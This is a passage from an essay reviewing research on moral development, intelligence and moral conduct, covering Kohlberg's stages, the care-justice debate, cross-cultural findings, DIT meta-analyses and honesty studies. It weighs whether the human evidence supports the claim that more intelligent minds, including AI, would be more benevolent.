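If Turiel is right, people agree on morality more widely than Kohlberg thought, and from an earlier age. If a four-year-old already objects to hitting because it hurts, advanced reasoning can't be what first brought people to agree that hitting is wrong.

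### Care and justice

Carol Gilligan made the best-known criticism of the higher stages in her book *In a Different Voice* (1982). She argued that Kohlberg's theory, built on interviews with boys, favoured a morality of justice and rights over one of care and responsibility, which she thought suited women's moral outlook better. A woman might respond to the Heinz dilemma by asking who will look after the wife while her husband is in prison, and whether someone could persuade the druggist to change his mind. These are important questions, but a scorer looking for principles of justice may place her at stage 3.

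The difference between the sexes has turned out to be small. In *Gender Differences in Moral Orientation*, Jaffee and Hyde combined earlier studies and found that women used care reasoning more than men by 0.28 standard deviations, and men used justice reasoning more than women by 0.19. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen woman would use more care reasoning than a randomly chosen man about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

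Women don't do noticeably worse on the tests either. Snarey and Samuelson conclude from a large body of research that the current interview scoring has no significant bias against women, and that women do slightly better than men on the DIT. In Dawson's pooled data, older men scored slightly higher than older women, but sex accounted for only 0.3 per cent of the variation in scores.

Gilligan had a stronger case that Kohlberg's theory leaves out care. Kohlberg maintained that his idea of justice included it, but Snarey and Samuelson argue that both sexes reason about care, that Kohlberg's dilemmas and scoring manual represent it badly, and that it cannot be reduced to a part of justice.

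The omission matters more to the convergence claim than the difference between men and women does. Care for particular people is the closest thing in this research to benevolence, and Kohlberg placed it mainly at a stage that people are supposed to move beyond. If care and justice are both mature ways of thinking, two thoughtful, equally developed adults could weigh them differently and disagree about what to do.

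### Politics at the top of the scale

In a 1983 study, the psychologist Nicholas Emler and his colleagues asked conservatives to complete the DIT as a political radical would, and the conservatives' scores rose. This is surprising on Kohlberg's theory, because people should have trouble recognising reasoning more advanced than their own. The result suggests that these participants could recognise postconventional considerations but had ranked them below others because they disagreed with them. Emler and his colleagues concluded that the test measured political outlook as much as moral development.

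Rest and colleagues treat moral judgment and political views as related but distinct, like height and weight. They accept that people who put maintaining norms first often hold conservative views, and that postconventional thinkers usually find liberal views more congenial. But they argue that both the left and the right have crude and sophisticated forms. They criticise both the anticommunist campaigns of the 1950s and the "political correctness" of the 1980s, and they count the philosopher Michael Sandel, whom they class as a conservative, as postconventional.

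This is a good answer to the charge that the DIT measures only politics, but a weaker one to the suggestion that low scorers already understand the considerations they rank low. A conservative may understand an argument about rights and still give more weight to respect for the law. If many low scorers are like him, making them better reasoners would not necessarily raise their scores. The experiment can't establish how many there are, because some participants may have chosen items that sounded like a radical's opinions without understanding the reasoning behind them.

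### Villages, cities and different endpoints

Researchers have also given Kohlberg's interview to people in many other countries, including Mexico, Turkey, Israel, Kenya and India. In Crain's summary, people generally move through the stages in the same order, but they move at different speeds and stop at different stages. Most middle-class adults in American cities reach stage 4, and a small percentage use some stage 5 reasoning. Results are fairly similar in cities elsewhere. In isolated villages and tribal communities, researchers rarely find an adult beyond stage 3.

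John Snarey's 1985 review of the cross-cultural research found the first four stages in virtually all cultural groups. It found principled reasoning, to some degree, in all complex societies with elaborate education systems, such as India, Japan and Taiwan. Boyes and Walker (1988), in *Implications of Cultural Diversity for the Universality Claims of Kohlberg's Theory*, concluded that the criteria for a strict stage model hold universally. The teaching text *Cultural Considerations of Kohlberg's Theory* cites Snarey's review and a 2007 review on the same question, by Gibbs, Snarey and two colleagues, as support for the view that people in different cultures move through the stages in the same order but at different rates.

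Kohlberg's explanation for the villages was that norms of care and empathy work well where everyone knows everyone else, so people meet few problems that stage 3 thinking can't handle. These norms have little hold on strangers in a city, so a villager who moves there starts to see why people need laws. If she goes on to university, her teachers may question assumptions she grew up with, and she may begin to ask what makes a law good.

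This could mean that everyone would reach the highest stage if they had the right experiences. It could also mean that each stage suits a certain kind of society, and that the stage a person reaches depends on the problems they face there as well as on their ability to reason. In that case, a villager at stage 3 lacks nothing she needs to treat the people around her well, and she may be as benevolent as a city lawyer at stage 5. We can't tell from the reviews which reading is right, because the societies in which principled reasoning appears have both more schooling and more complicated institutions.

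The anthropologist Richard Shweder questioned whether Kohlberg's highest stages are the highest for everyone. He and his colleagues distinguished three kinds of moral concern: autonomy, community and divinity. Kohlberg's higher stages fit best with autonomy because they emphasize individual rights. *Cultural Considerations of Kohlberg's Theory* makes the related criticism that placing individual principles above tradition and law conflicts with the values of collectivist cultures. Someone who had thought carefully about what people owe their parents, or God, might reach conclusions that a scorer would mark as merely conventional.

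Snarey and Samuelson partly agree. They report that research with non-Western groups, and with American groups of non-European descent, has found a variety of genuine ethical principles missing from Kohlberg's theory and scoring manual. This helps explain why scorers find so little postconventional reasoning in some places. But it also counts against a common endpoint, since the principles people arrive at differ.

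Critics of the cultural view think it exaggerates how similar the members of a society are. *Moral lives across cultures* objects to describing entire societies, or even continents, as individualist or collectivist, because this plays down the differences within them. Rest and colleagues accept that communities may settle on different moralities, but deny that this makes every morality as good as any other. Members of a community can still debate what they have agreed on and check it against their ideals and their judgements about particular cases.

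Dahl and Srinivasan find that all communities share a basic concern with protecting and promoting other people's welfare, and that most children everywhere think unprovoked violence is wrong. But children in different cultures disagree about whether someone may use force to defend their honour or because an authority ordered it. People also disagree, within and between communities, about which groups deserve loyalty and what moral standing different creatures have. These last disagreements bear directly on benevolence, because two people can be equally concerned about welfare while one of them leaves out foreigners or animals.

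The psychologist Jensen argues that humans are born with a shared moral heritage and then diverge as they grow up, in directions shaped by culture. If she is right, people's moral views are most alike at the start of life, which is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if moral development led to convergence. Her account is compatible with the order of stages that Kohlberg found, because people can learn to justify their views in similar ways while the views themselves grow further apart. People do converge to a limited degree as they grow up. In virtually every culture studied, they stop relying on punishment and personal advantage as their main reasons and give more weight to what others need and expect. But few people reach the principled stages, and those who do have not settled on the same principles.

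## Whether more intelligent people reason better about morality

Few people reason at Kohlberg's highest stages, but those who do could still be the most intelligent. The convergence claim requires something like this, because its first step is that ability improves moral reasoning. Some writers considered this settled long ago, including Wiggam, who announced in 1941 that science had shown that moral character rises with intelligence. Fasko and Fair (2025), who review this research in *Intelligence and Moral Development*, point out that he never named the character tests he relied on. Later researchers have also found a link, but a much weaker one than Wiggam's confidence suggests.

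### How strong the link is

Corcoran and colleagues combined 18 studies, with a total of 6,992 people, that compared DIT scores with some measure of academic ability, such as grades, a college entrance exam or a vocabulary test. The average correlation was 0.24, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. The correlation here is 0.24, so differences in ability account for about 6 per cent of the variation in DIT scores.

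Suppose Nadia's ability is two standard deviations above average, higher than about 98 per cent of people's. If both measures follow a bell curve, people as able as Nadia will on average score 2 × 0.24 = 0.48 standard deviations above the mean on the DIT, which is higher than about 68 per cent of people. Almost a third of them would still score below the mean.

The correlation was more than twice as large in small samples as in large ones, which makes a difference to these figures:

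| Samples | Correlation | Variation shared | Average DIT score of people as able as Nadia | Share of them below the DIT mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with more than 250 people | 0.15 | 2% | 0.30 SD above the mean | 38% |
| All 19 | 0.24 | 6% | 0.48 SD above the mean | 31% |
| 12 with 250 people or fewer | 0.33 | 11% | 0.66 SD above the mean | 24% |

Small studies often show larger effects because researchers are less likely to publish a small study that found nothing. Corcoran and colleagues calculate that it would take 1,323 missing studies with null results to cancel the overall correlation, so there is very probably some link. But far fewer missing studies could have made the link look stronger than it is. The choice of tests may also have contributed to the difference between small and large studies. All the large studies used grades or entrance exams, while several of the small ones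 used vocabulary tests, which tend to correlate more strongly with the DIT.

Other features of the data make the correlation look too small. The DIT has some measurement error, and correcting for that alone would raise 0.24 to about 0.27. Most participants were students, who vary less in ability than the general population, and a narrow range of ability lowers a correlation. The link among all adults may therefore be somewhat stronger than 0.24. Even so, nothing in these studies suggests that it is strong. They also don't show that ability causes the higher scores, since able students may have had more schooling, or parents who talked with them about moral questions.

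### Moral reasoning or a good vocabulary

The DIT's items are only fragments of arguments, so a person with a large vocabulary may find it easier to work out what they mean without having thought any harder about right and wrong.

Sanders, Lubinski and Benbow (1995) tested this possibility in *Does the Defining Issues Test Measure Psychological Phenomena Distinct from Verbal Ability?* In two studies, they gave the DIT to adolescents in the top 0.5 per cent of intellectual ability. The adolescents scored higher than both peers of average ability and college freshmen four or five years older. But Sanders and colleagues traced the advantage to verbal ability, not to any other characteristic they examined, and concluded that the DIT was "simply another way of measuring verbal ability". The same explanation could apply to the high scores of the gifted Australian children and the language model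 GPT-4, which Thompson offers as evidence that intelligence makes people kind.

Thoma, Narvaez, Rest and Derryberry replied in 1999. According to Corcoran and colleagues, they argued that Sanders and colleagues had compared the DIT with non-cognitive measures, and that a test of moral thinking should not be expected to relate strongly to these. They also reviewed other research on the DIT and concluded that the test provides information that neither verbal ability nor political attitudes can explain.

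The correlations in the meta-analysis support part of each side's case. Among 117 American undergraduates, DIT scores correlated at 0.37 with a test of defining words, but at only 0.11 with a test of following logical steps. Tirri and Pehkonen found that Raven's test, which uses patterns instead of words, did not predict moral reasoning. Verbal ability therefore seems to matter more than other kinds of ability. But a correlation of 0.37 means that the two tests share only about 14 per cent of their variation. Two good vocabulary tests would share far more, so the DIT can't be just another vocabulary test.

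Vocabulary may still be the main reason more intelligent people do better on the test. Someone's score might depend on their upbringing, their politics and how much they have thought about justice, with intelligence adding only a better grasp of the wording. That would weaken the first link, even if Thoma and colleagues are right about the test.

A defender of the link can answer that verbal ability is a central part of intelligence, and that understanding words such as "rights" or "legitimate" is part of thinking well about them. To test this, researchers could rewrite the DIT's items in very simple language and read them aloud. If the gifted adolescents' advantage disappeared, it would have come from reading. Researchers could also compare people with equal vocabularies to see whether those with higher DIT scores differ in other ways the theory predicts, such as how they judge laws or how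 they behave. Sanders and colleagues recommended that later studies of moral reasoning always measure verbal ability, which would make that comparison possible.

### Six- to eight-year-olds

Most of this research concerns teenagers and adults, who have had years to turn ability into knowledge. Beißert and Hasselhorn (2016), in *Individual Differences in Moral Development*, looked for a link between intelligence and moral development in 129 German children aged six to eight. About half attended enrichment programmes for gifted children. The children took a non-verbal intelligence test and heard four picture stories, in which a child refused to share, stole sweets, hid someone's property or picked on someone. Interviewers asked the participants whether each act was okay, how they would feel if they had done it themselves, and why.

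Every child said that every act was wrong. Most gave moral reasons, such as that the act was unfair or would hurt the other child. The more intelligent children were no more likely to give such reasons, with correlations ranging from −0.12 to 0.10 across the four stories.

Since so many children gave moral reasons, there was little variation for intelligence to explain. But the children differed more in what Beißert and Hasselhorn called moral motivation. A child got the most points for saying they would feel bad and giving a moral reason for it, and fewer for fearing punishment. Scores ranged from 0 to 8 and averaged 5.5. Intelligence did not predict these scores either.

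Fasko and Fair find several flaws in Beißert and Hasselhorn's study. Teachers had chosen the children for the gifted programmes. Some children did the interview at home and others at school, where the distractions may have differed. And the intelligence test measured only inductive reasoning, the ability to find patterns and rules, which is just one part of intelligence. Fasko and Fair make a related criticism of studies that did find an advantage for gifted children, because many of them treated being in a gifted programme as proof of high intelligence, whereas Beißert and Hasselhorn tested every child.

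The choice of test probably matters most. If the link in older people depends on verbal ability, a non-verbal test would probably miss it. The sample of 129 children was also fairly small, which gave the study about a four in five chance of detecting a correlation of 0.24, but only about a two in five chance of detecting one of 0.15. The study is therefore good evidence against a strong link between pattern reasoning and moral development at this age, but weak evidence about weaker links, other abilities or other ages.

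### What able people conclude and value

People with equally high DIT scores can still disagree about what to do, so the convergence claim holds only if able people's conclusions and values also move in the same direction.

*Bright mind, moral mind?* (Bostyn, De Keersmaecker and colleagues, 2019) examines people's conclusions about dilemmas in which someone can save several people by sacrificing one, as when a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander sends it towards someone else. A consequentialist judges acts by their results and would usually make the sacrifice. A deontologist thinks some acts, such as killing an innocent person, can be wrong even when they have better results. According to a leading theory in psychology, people reach the consequentialist answer by deliberate reasoning and the deontological one by quick emotional reactions. If so, one might expect people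 who reason better to favour sacrifice.

In three studies with a total of 675 people, intelligence had almost no correlation with consequentialist judgement (−0.02) or deontological judgement (0.04), and neither correlation differed reliably from zero. The first two studies used a timed test of logic problems and the third used a vocabulary test, so the result doesn't depend on a single kind of ability. Bostyn and colleagues calculated that the data favoured no link over the expected positive link by about 7 to 1.

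This shows that able people don't lean towards either answer more than others do, but not how much they agree with one another. They could be more evenly divided than everyone else, or cluster around a moderate position, and the correlation might be zero in both cases. Bostyn and colleagues also warn against applying the result beyond sacrificial dilemmas. Intelligence might still correlate with accepting other consequentialist ideas, such as the view that strangers' welfare counts as much as friends', which is much closer to benevolence than a willingness to sacrifice someone.

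Zakharin and Bates (2025), in *Higher cognitive ability linked to weaker moral foundations in UK adults*, examined how strongly people hold moral values. Their two studies, with 1,320 participants in total, used a questionnaire about six "moral foundations", which are intuitive concerns that some psychologists think underlie moral judgement: care, equality, proportionality (people getting what they deserve), loyalty, authority and purity. Dolan (2025), in *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds*, reports that people who did better on verbal, numerical and abstract reasoning tests endorsed all six less strongly. The associations were modest but appeared in both studies, and Zakharin and Bates had registered their hypotheses before the second.

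Most people who believe in convergence would not be troubled by weaker endorsement of purity or authority, since they might expect intelligent people to outgrow those concerns. Weaker endorsement of care is harder for them to explain. Analytical thinking may dampen the emotional reactions behind all six foundations. Or intelligent people may be more cautious about agreeing with any broad statement because they can think of exceptions, which would lower all six scores even if they cared about others just as much.

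A much larger study points the other way. Anglim and Marty (2024) analysed intelligence tests and values questionnaires that 15,552 Australian adults had completed when applying for jobs. People with higher general intelligence gave more weight to benevolence, which in this questionnaire means helping others, and to universalism, which includes tolerance and understanding. They gave less weight to security, tradition and conformity.

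*Intelligent individuals tend to value self-directedness and benevolence, study finds* (Hedrih, 2024) reports that all the associations between intelligence and values were weak. Benevolence was linked only to crystallised intelligence (the knowledge and vocabulary people build up over time), not to fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems). This fits the DIT findings, in which verbal ability also mattered more than logic. But the participants were applying for jobs, and well-read applicants may know better which values employers like to see.

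These results can all be true because the tests measure different things. If Nadia also has a large vocabulary, she can see the point of a DIT item about basic rights, and she ranks it highly. In the trolley dilemma, she understands the arguments on both sides and could choose either. On a questionnaire about how much she cares about people who suffer, she may choose a moderate answer because she can think of cases in which caring isn't enough. On another about what matters to her in life, she may still put helping people above keeping up traditions. Researchers usually score this second kind of questionnaire by how much a person values one thing compared with the rest, so benevolence can rank high even for someone who agrees only mildly with moral statements in general.

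However, if more intelligent people were clearly more benevolent, these results should be more consistent. The most favourable result is a weak association between job applicants' vocabulary size and how much they said they valued helping others.

### Whether intelligence helps people learn whatever values they are taught

The link with crystallised intelligence suggests that values may depend on what people have learned as well as on how well they think. Joshua Isen and his colleagues explored this in *Is Progressive Ideology on the Test?*, which Petrova (2026) describes in *Intelligence predicts progressive views, but only after college*. They measured the attitudes of 2,769 young people at ages 17, 24 and 29, using a long-running study of twins and their families in Minnesota. The questions covered topics such as obscenity, religious authority and strict discipline for children.

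At 17, more intelligent participants were no more progressive than the others. Those who later went to a four-year university were slightly more traditional. During their twenties, participants who went to college became less traditional, and the most intelligent of them changed the most. Those who never went to college became slightly more traditional, and intelligence didn't measurably affect how their views changed. Isen and his colleagues found a similar pattern among 3,291 of the parents. Intelligence strongly predicted nontraditional views among parents who had been to college, but only weakly among those who had stopped after high school.

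If intelligence by itself led people to progressive values, it should have had some effect on those who didn't go to college. A simpler explanation is that intelligent students absorb what their college teaches more quickly and thoroughly. They might also notice more readily which views carry prestige, and adjust their own to match.

Following the psychologist Keith Stanovich, Fasko and Fair separate the mental abilities that intelligence tests measure from "mindware", the rules and methods of thinking that a person has learned. In one of their examples, a disease affects 2 people in 10,000, and a test detects almost every case but also gives a positive result for 5 per cent of healthy people. About 500 healthy people would test positive for every 2 who are ill, so a patient who tests positive has about a 1 in 250 chance of having the disease. Many people assume that the patient probably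 has it, and a clever person who has never learned to ask how common the disease is can easily make the same mistake. Fasko and Fair think moral principles are also learned and may be incomplete or faulty, and on this view a quick learner with bad teachers could end up with worse values than a slow one.

The Minnesota study can't establish this on its own. All the students went to college in the same country in the same era, so the data can't show what able students would learn from teachers with opposite values. Someone who believes in convergence could say that college exposed students to good arguments, and that the more intelligent ones were better able to see their force. To test whether able students respond to good arguments or learn whatever values they are taught, researchers would need to track how their views change at institutions that teach strongly traditional or authoritarian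 values. One small study in the DIT meta-analysis comes a little closer. Among 56 seniors at a Bible college, knowledge of the Bible correlated with DIT scores at 0.38. Good students may do well on both tests whatever their college teaches, but the study didn't track changes in their values.

Caution is also warranted because students chose whether and where to go to college, and people who skip it often marry and have children earlier, which could make them more traditional. The sample was mostly white and from one part of the United States. *The clashing nature of rebelliousness* (2022) offers another explanation for the weak link at 17. In a sample of 3,330 adolescents, those with nontraditional attitudes had lower grades and used more drugs and alcohol, both of which were associated with lower intelligence. The link may therefore have been weak because the nontraditional teenagers included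 both clever sceptics and less intelligent teenagers in trouble. It is harder to see how this would explain why intelligence made no difference over the following twelve years to people who never went to college.

Research has found that the link between intelligence and trust also depends on people's surroundings. PsyPost's *Intelligence makes people more trusting* reports that people with higher ability tended to trust others more, but the link was only about half as strong among those who had a disadvantaged childhood. The University of Bath's *Childhood disadvantage can limit the social benefits of intelligence later in life* suggests that people in harsh environments have fewer chances to learn that trust is rewarded. An intelligent child in a dangerous neighbourhood may correctly learn that trust often goes unrewarded there.

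### Why the link can't be extended to other minds

A correlation of 0.24 means that each additional standard deviation of ability goes with moral reasoning about a quarter of a standard deviation higher, on average. That doesn't justify extending the trend to conclude that a superintelligence would be extraordinarily moral. Myers and Everett's participants seem to have made a similar inference about OmegaAI when they expected a more intelligent machine to be more moral.

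The linear relationship between ability and DIT score can't continue indefinitely. Suppose, with invented figures, that the average DIT score is 40 and the standard deviation is 15. Each standard deviation of ability then adds 0.24 × 15 = 3.6 points, so a mind 20 standard deviations above the human average would score 40 + 72 = 112, above the test's maximum of 95. The trend must flatten at some point, but we can't tell from the data where it flattens or whether scores later fall. Even the gifted adolescents whom Sanders and colleagues studied were only about the most able 1 in 200.

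An IQ score describes where a person stands among other people of the same age. An IQ of 130, for example, means scoring higher than about 98 per cent of them. The score doesn't measure an amount of intelligence the way metres measure length, so "20 standard deviations above average" has no clear meaning for a mind unlike any human's.

The direction of the link between intelligence and moral reasoning depends on the conditions in which people were studied, so a supporter of convergence can't assume that more intelligence will always go with at least somewhat better moral reasoning. In a primary school, taller pupils read better on average because they are older, so we can't infer that height goes with reading ability outside the school. Everyone who took the DIT had a human brain and a human upbringing. If ability helps mainly by letting people learn more from that upbringing, it may not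 improve the moral reasoning of a mind that never had one. Even among the people studied in Minnesota, the link depended largely on whether they had gone to college.

An explanation of how intelligence improves moral reasoning could justify extrapolating the human trend beyond humans, if there were also evidence that the same process would work in a very different mind. Kohlberg offered such an explanation, but he thought people also need experience settling disputes with others to reason better about morality.

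Differences between human brains can also impair moral learning without lowering intelligence. Fasko and Fair cite a study by Anderson and colleagues of people whose prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, had been damaged before they were 16 months old. Their language and intelligence were normal, but they never learned ordinary moral rules, and as they grew up they stole from shops and did not respond to punishment.

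## Whether better moral reasoning leads to better conduct

In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May of Teachers College, Columbia University, gave American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal, and recorded what they did. They tested 10,865 pupils for honesty, for about four hours each (Fairchild 2006). The project is still one of the largest attempts to find out whether people who know what is right also do it, which is the second step in the argument from human development to benevolence.

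### Cheating, lying and stealing at school

In one test, pupils answered vocabulary questions and handed in their papers, and the researchers secretly copied the answers so that they could detect any later changes. At a later lesson, they returned the papers with an answer key and left the pupils to mark their own work unsupervised. In another test, pupils had to solve a puzzle with their eyes shut, and the chance of solving one version three times in a row without peeping was 1 in 4,096. To test for stealing, the researchers handed out numbered boxes of puzzles, each containing a dime, and checked which boxes came back without one.

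Hartshorne and May found that children's honesty in one situation only weakly predicted their honesty in another. A child who cheated in class by changing answers might not steal a dime. They concluded that there is no general trait of honesty, and that children's conduct depends mostly on the situation and on what they have learned in similar ones. They called this the "doctrine of specificity".

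The evidence does not fully support the doctrine. One test is a poor measure of a person's honesty, just as one exam question is a poor measure of their French. Suppose, for illustration, that any two honesty tests correlate at 0.2 and that moral reasoning correlates with each test at 0.15. Its correlation with the total score on ten tests would then be 0.15 × √10 / √(1 + 9 × 0.2) = 0.28. Moral reasoning can therefore correlate weakly with a single act but more strongly with how someone behaves over time.

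Hartshorne and May also tested what the children knew about right and wrong. Kohlberg had not yet proposed his stages, and these tests scored children's verdicts rather than their reasons. In one item, a boy called John cheats on a test to help his class win a contest for high grades. Of 358 pupils, 299 said John was wrong, but 216 of those (72 per cent) cheated at least once when the researchers gave them the chance.

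Hartshorne and May found that moral knowledge predicted behaviour much better for whole classes than for individual pupils. Among 457 pupils in 16 classes, scores on one knowledge test correlated with cheating at −0.18. For class averages, the correlation was −0.80, or −0.73 after allowing for differences in intelligence. Hartshorne and May thought each class had a shared code that influenced what its members said and did. If so, a class could score well on both measures even if the pupils who knew most about right and wrong cheated as often as the others. Similarly, even if societies became kinder as they became better educated, the better-educated people in them may not be kinder than the rest.

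### From Blasi's review to the meta-analyses

Kohlberg's interview let researchers compare people's conduct with the reasons for their moral verdicts as well as the verdicts themselves. In *Bridging Moral Cognition and Moral Action* (1980), the psychologist Augusto Blasi reviewed research on delinquency, honesty, altruism, conformity and other real-life behaviour. He found that it generally supported the view that moral reasoning matters for action, with qualifications in each area.

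Of the 15 studies of delinquency he selected, 10 found that young offenders reasoned at a lower stage than other young people. This gap appeared in nine of the 11 studies in which participants had to produce their own arguments, but in none of the three in which they judged ready-made ones. A teenager may recognise a good reason when he reads it but not think of it when a friend suggests stealing a car.

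Counting studies for and against can't show how strong the link is. *Moral Reasoning and Personal Behavior* (Villegas de Posada and Vargas-Trujillo, 2015) added later research to Blasi's collection and combined the results of 151 studies spanning 71 years. Moral development correlated at a little over 0.20 with each of altruism, resistance to conformity and real-life behaviour. The correlation with honesty was lower.

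*Association between Moral Reasoning and Moral Behavior* (Wu and Liu, 2014) combined 50 studies with 16,738 participants. Moral reasoning correlated at 0.238 with ethical behaviour and at −0.188 with immoral behaviour, so it accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in the first and 4 per cent in the second. If we divided people into a better and a worse half on each measure, a correlation of 0.238 would mean that about 58 of every 100 people in the better half for moral reasoning were also in the better half for ethical behaviour, while the other 42 were in the worse half.

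Both teams think their results show that the psychologists who dismissed moral reasoning as unimportant were wrong. Villegas de Posada and Vargas-Trujillo also conclude that teaching people to reason better is a good way to improve their behaviour. The first conclusion is fair, because a link that appears across so many studies is unlikely to be an accident. Correlations alone can't establish the second. For example, parents who discuss moral questions with their children may also supervise them closely. The discussions could then improve the children's reasoning and the supervision could improve their behaviour, without better reasoning causing better behaviour.

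The weak result for honesty matters for the convergence claim because better reasoners seem to have the smallest advantage where reputation gives them the least reason to behave well. People taking an honesty test usually think they can cheat without anyone finding out, whereas they often help others, or stand up to a group, in full view. A less troubling explanation may be that people at every stage can see some reason not to cheat, so their stage makes less difference to cheating than to a choice on which the stages tend to disagree.

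What people say they would do is also a poor guide to honesty. *Cognitive morality and cheating behavior in religious and secular school children* compared 57 sixth-grade pupils at religious schools with 68 at secular ones. The religious pupils scored higher on moral reasoning and on a paper-and-pencil test of resistance to temptation, but they resisted temptation less well than the secular pupils when they had a real chance to cheat.

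### Why young offenders may exaggerate the link

The strongest correlations come from studies that compare young offenders with other young people. Stams and colleagues (2006) combined 50 of these studies, which covered 2,316 delinquents and 2,498 others. The delinquents scored 0.76 standard deviations lower on moral reasoning. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen non-delinquent would score higher than a randomly chosen delinquent about 70 per cent of the time. *Moral reasoning in adolescent offenders*, a later review of 72 studies by Férriz Romeral, Sobral Fernández and Gómez Fraguela, found a correlation of −0.336 between moral reasoning and officially recorded delinquency.

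These results look much stronger than Wu and Liu's correlation of −0.188 for immoral behaviour in general, partly because of how researchers choose their samples. They recruit roughly equal numbers of offenders and non-offenders, and with equal groups a gap of 0.76 standard deviations amounts to a correlation of about 0.36. If only 5 per cent of the teenagers in a town were offenders and the gap were just as wide, the correlation across the town would be about 0.16.

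Detention may also hold back moral reasoning, since locked institutions offer little practice in settling disputes, which Kohlberg thought people need to develop it. In the studies that Stams and colleagues reviewed, the gap was 0.82 standard deviations for samples made up mostly of detained offenders and 0.52 for the rest. It reached 1.34 where offenders had spent at least 18 months in detention. But courts tend to detain the most serious offenders longest, and those offenders may have reasoned poorly before they arrived. A judge may also be readier to detain a boy who says his victim deserved it than one who says he is sorry. The boy's poor moral argument would then help explain why he was detained without explaining why he committed the crime.

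Some offenders may reason badly because they have something to excuse. The psychologists Krebs and Denton argue that people often use moral judgements to justify what they have already done. Two studies that followed young people over time found that moral reasoning and delinquency influenced each other. In a 1984 experiment, Hains asked delinquent and non-delinquent boys to answer moral dilemmas first as themselves and then as if they were policemen. Both groups scored higher as policemen, so their ordinary scores did not reflect their best reasoning.

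Other differences between the groups complicate the comparison. The gap was 0.96 standard deviations when the delinquents had low intelligence and 0.50 when their intelligence was average. It was also wider in samples that included young people with psychopathy. Still, it remained sizeable in nearly every subgroup, so none of these differences seems to account for the whole gap.

Comparing offenders with one another avoids some of these problems. *Moral Development and Recidivism* (Van Vugt, Gibbs and colleagues, 2011) combined 19 studies of 15,992 offenders and found that those with more mature moral reasoning were less likely to reoffend. The correlation was 0.20, close to the results for people in general. It was 0.11 for moral emotions.

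Experiments that teach offenders to reason better come closest to testing whether better reasoning causes better conduct. Arbuthnot and Gordon reported in 1988 that raising young offenders' moral judgement also improved their behaviour. A 1993 programme by Leeman, Gibbs and Fuller did not immediately improve moral judgement, but participants whose judgement did improve were less likely to have reoffended a year after release. This result is harder to interpret, because better reasoning may have kept them out of trouble, or a steady job and new friends may have improved both their reasoning and their behaviour.

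### Strangers in a prisoner's dilemma

Most people never commit a serious crime, so researchers also need to test whether moral reasoning affects ordinary choices between one's own interests and someone else's. *Moral reasoning and moral competence as predictors of cooperative behavior* (Miranda-Rodríguez, Leenen and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 189 students at Mexican universities, most of them women and most studying psychology.

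The students first took the revised DIT (DIT-2) as a measure of moral reasoning. After the game described below, they took psychologist Georg Lind's Moral Competence Test. Test-takers rate arguments for and against a decision, and they score well if they rate arguments consistently by the kind of moral reasoning involved, including arguments against their own side. Someone who praises every argument for her own view and rejects every argument against it gets a low score, however sophisticated her reasons are. Scores on the two tests correlated at only 0.17 in this sample.

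Groups of six to ten students then played a prisoner's dilemma online, in which each player chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In the ten-player version, two players who both cooperated got 24 pesos each, and two who both defected got 18 each. If one defected and the other cooperated, the defector got 30 and the cooperator 12. A player therefore earned 6 pesos more by defecting, whatever the other did, but both earned more if they both cooperated than if they both defected.

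Each student played every other student in the group once, and nobody learned how a partner had treated other people. A selfish player had no reason to cooperate, because she could not build a reputation or have a favour returned. This makes the game a fairly good test of whether moral reasoning improves conduct when people gain nothing by behaving well. The stakes were small, though, since six pesos was worth about 30 US cents.

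Miranda-Rodríguez and colleagues expected students with higher DIT-2 scores to cooperate more, but found no reliable difference. They estimated that a student one standard deviation above average would cooperate about 63 per cent of the time in the first round, compared with 60 per cent for an average student. Moral competence made even less difference.

Students who had cooperated with a defector became less willing to cooperate with the next person, even though that person had done nothing to them. The size of the drop depended on their scores on the two tests. The last column applies the study's estimates to a student who had a 60 per cent chance of cooperating beforehand.

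| Moral reasoning | Moral competence | Odds of cooperating multiplied by | Chance of cooperating after one such experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the median | Below the median | 0.51 | 43% |
| Above the median | Below the median | 0.69 | 51% |
| Below the median | Above the median | 0.75 | 53% |
| Above the median | Above the median | 1.01 | 60% |

Students who scored high on both tests did not change their behavior. They may have seen that it would be unfair to punish a stranger for what someone else had done, the kind of distinction one hopes a good moral reasoner will act on.

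But the evidence for this is fairly thin. Miranda-Rodríguez and colleagues ran eight tests, checking whether each of the two scores changed the effect of each of four kinds of earlier outcome. Two of the eight were significant, and if the tests were independent, chance alone would produce two or more significant results about 6 per cent of the time. The result for the DIT-2 only just reached significance. If the finding holds up, moral reasoning helps people stay cooperative after a bad experience but doesn't make them more generous to begin with.

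### What comes between judging and acting

Kohlberg and his colleague Candee explained part of the judgement-action gap by arguing that a person first judges what is right and then judges whether she is responsible for doing it. Maya may be sure that somebody ought to visit Daniel in hospital, but think that his sister is closer to him and will surely go, and so stay at home without feeling that she has done anything wrong. Kohlberg and Candee expected people at higher stages to hold themselves responsible more often, because they would accept fewer such excuses. Reasoning remains central to moral action in this account, since both steps are judgements.

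James Rest gave reasoning a smaller part. He argued that acting morally requires four things, and that any of them can fail:

- **Sensitivity.** Maya has to notice that Daniel is alone and frightened, and that a visit would help.
- **Judgement.** She has to work out that visiting is the right thing to do.
- **Motivation.** She has to put the visit ahead of other things she wants, such as a quiet evening indoors.
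- **Character.** She has to get up and go, and keep going when the first bus doesn't come.

James Rest argued that moral conduct requires moral sensitivity, judgement, motivation and persistence. His Defining Issues Test (DIT) measures only judgement. If he was right, we should not expect a high correlation between DIT scores and conduct, even if the test measures judgement perfectly. Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, could have the other three components and lack only the moral motivation.

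Young children can judge that an act is wrong without being motivated to avoid it. Malti and Krettenauer (2013) describe research in which four- and five-year-olds readily understood that it was wrong to victimise another child. But when researchers asked how the wrongdoer would feel, the children often did not mention guilt or any other moral emotion. Malti and Krettenauer also combined studies of children and adolescents, and found a correlation of 0.18 between the emotions participants expected to feel after acting well or badly and their actual behaviour.

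Blasi thought that moral judgements move people to act when being moral is an important part of who they think they are. Someone who sees herself as honest has a reason to return extra change besides the rule against keeping it, because keeping it would mean she isn't the person she thinks she is. Psychologists call this kind of self-image moral identity, and many expected it to predict conduct better than moral reasoning does.

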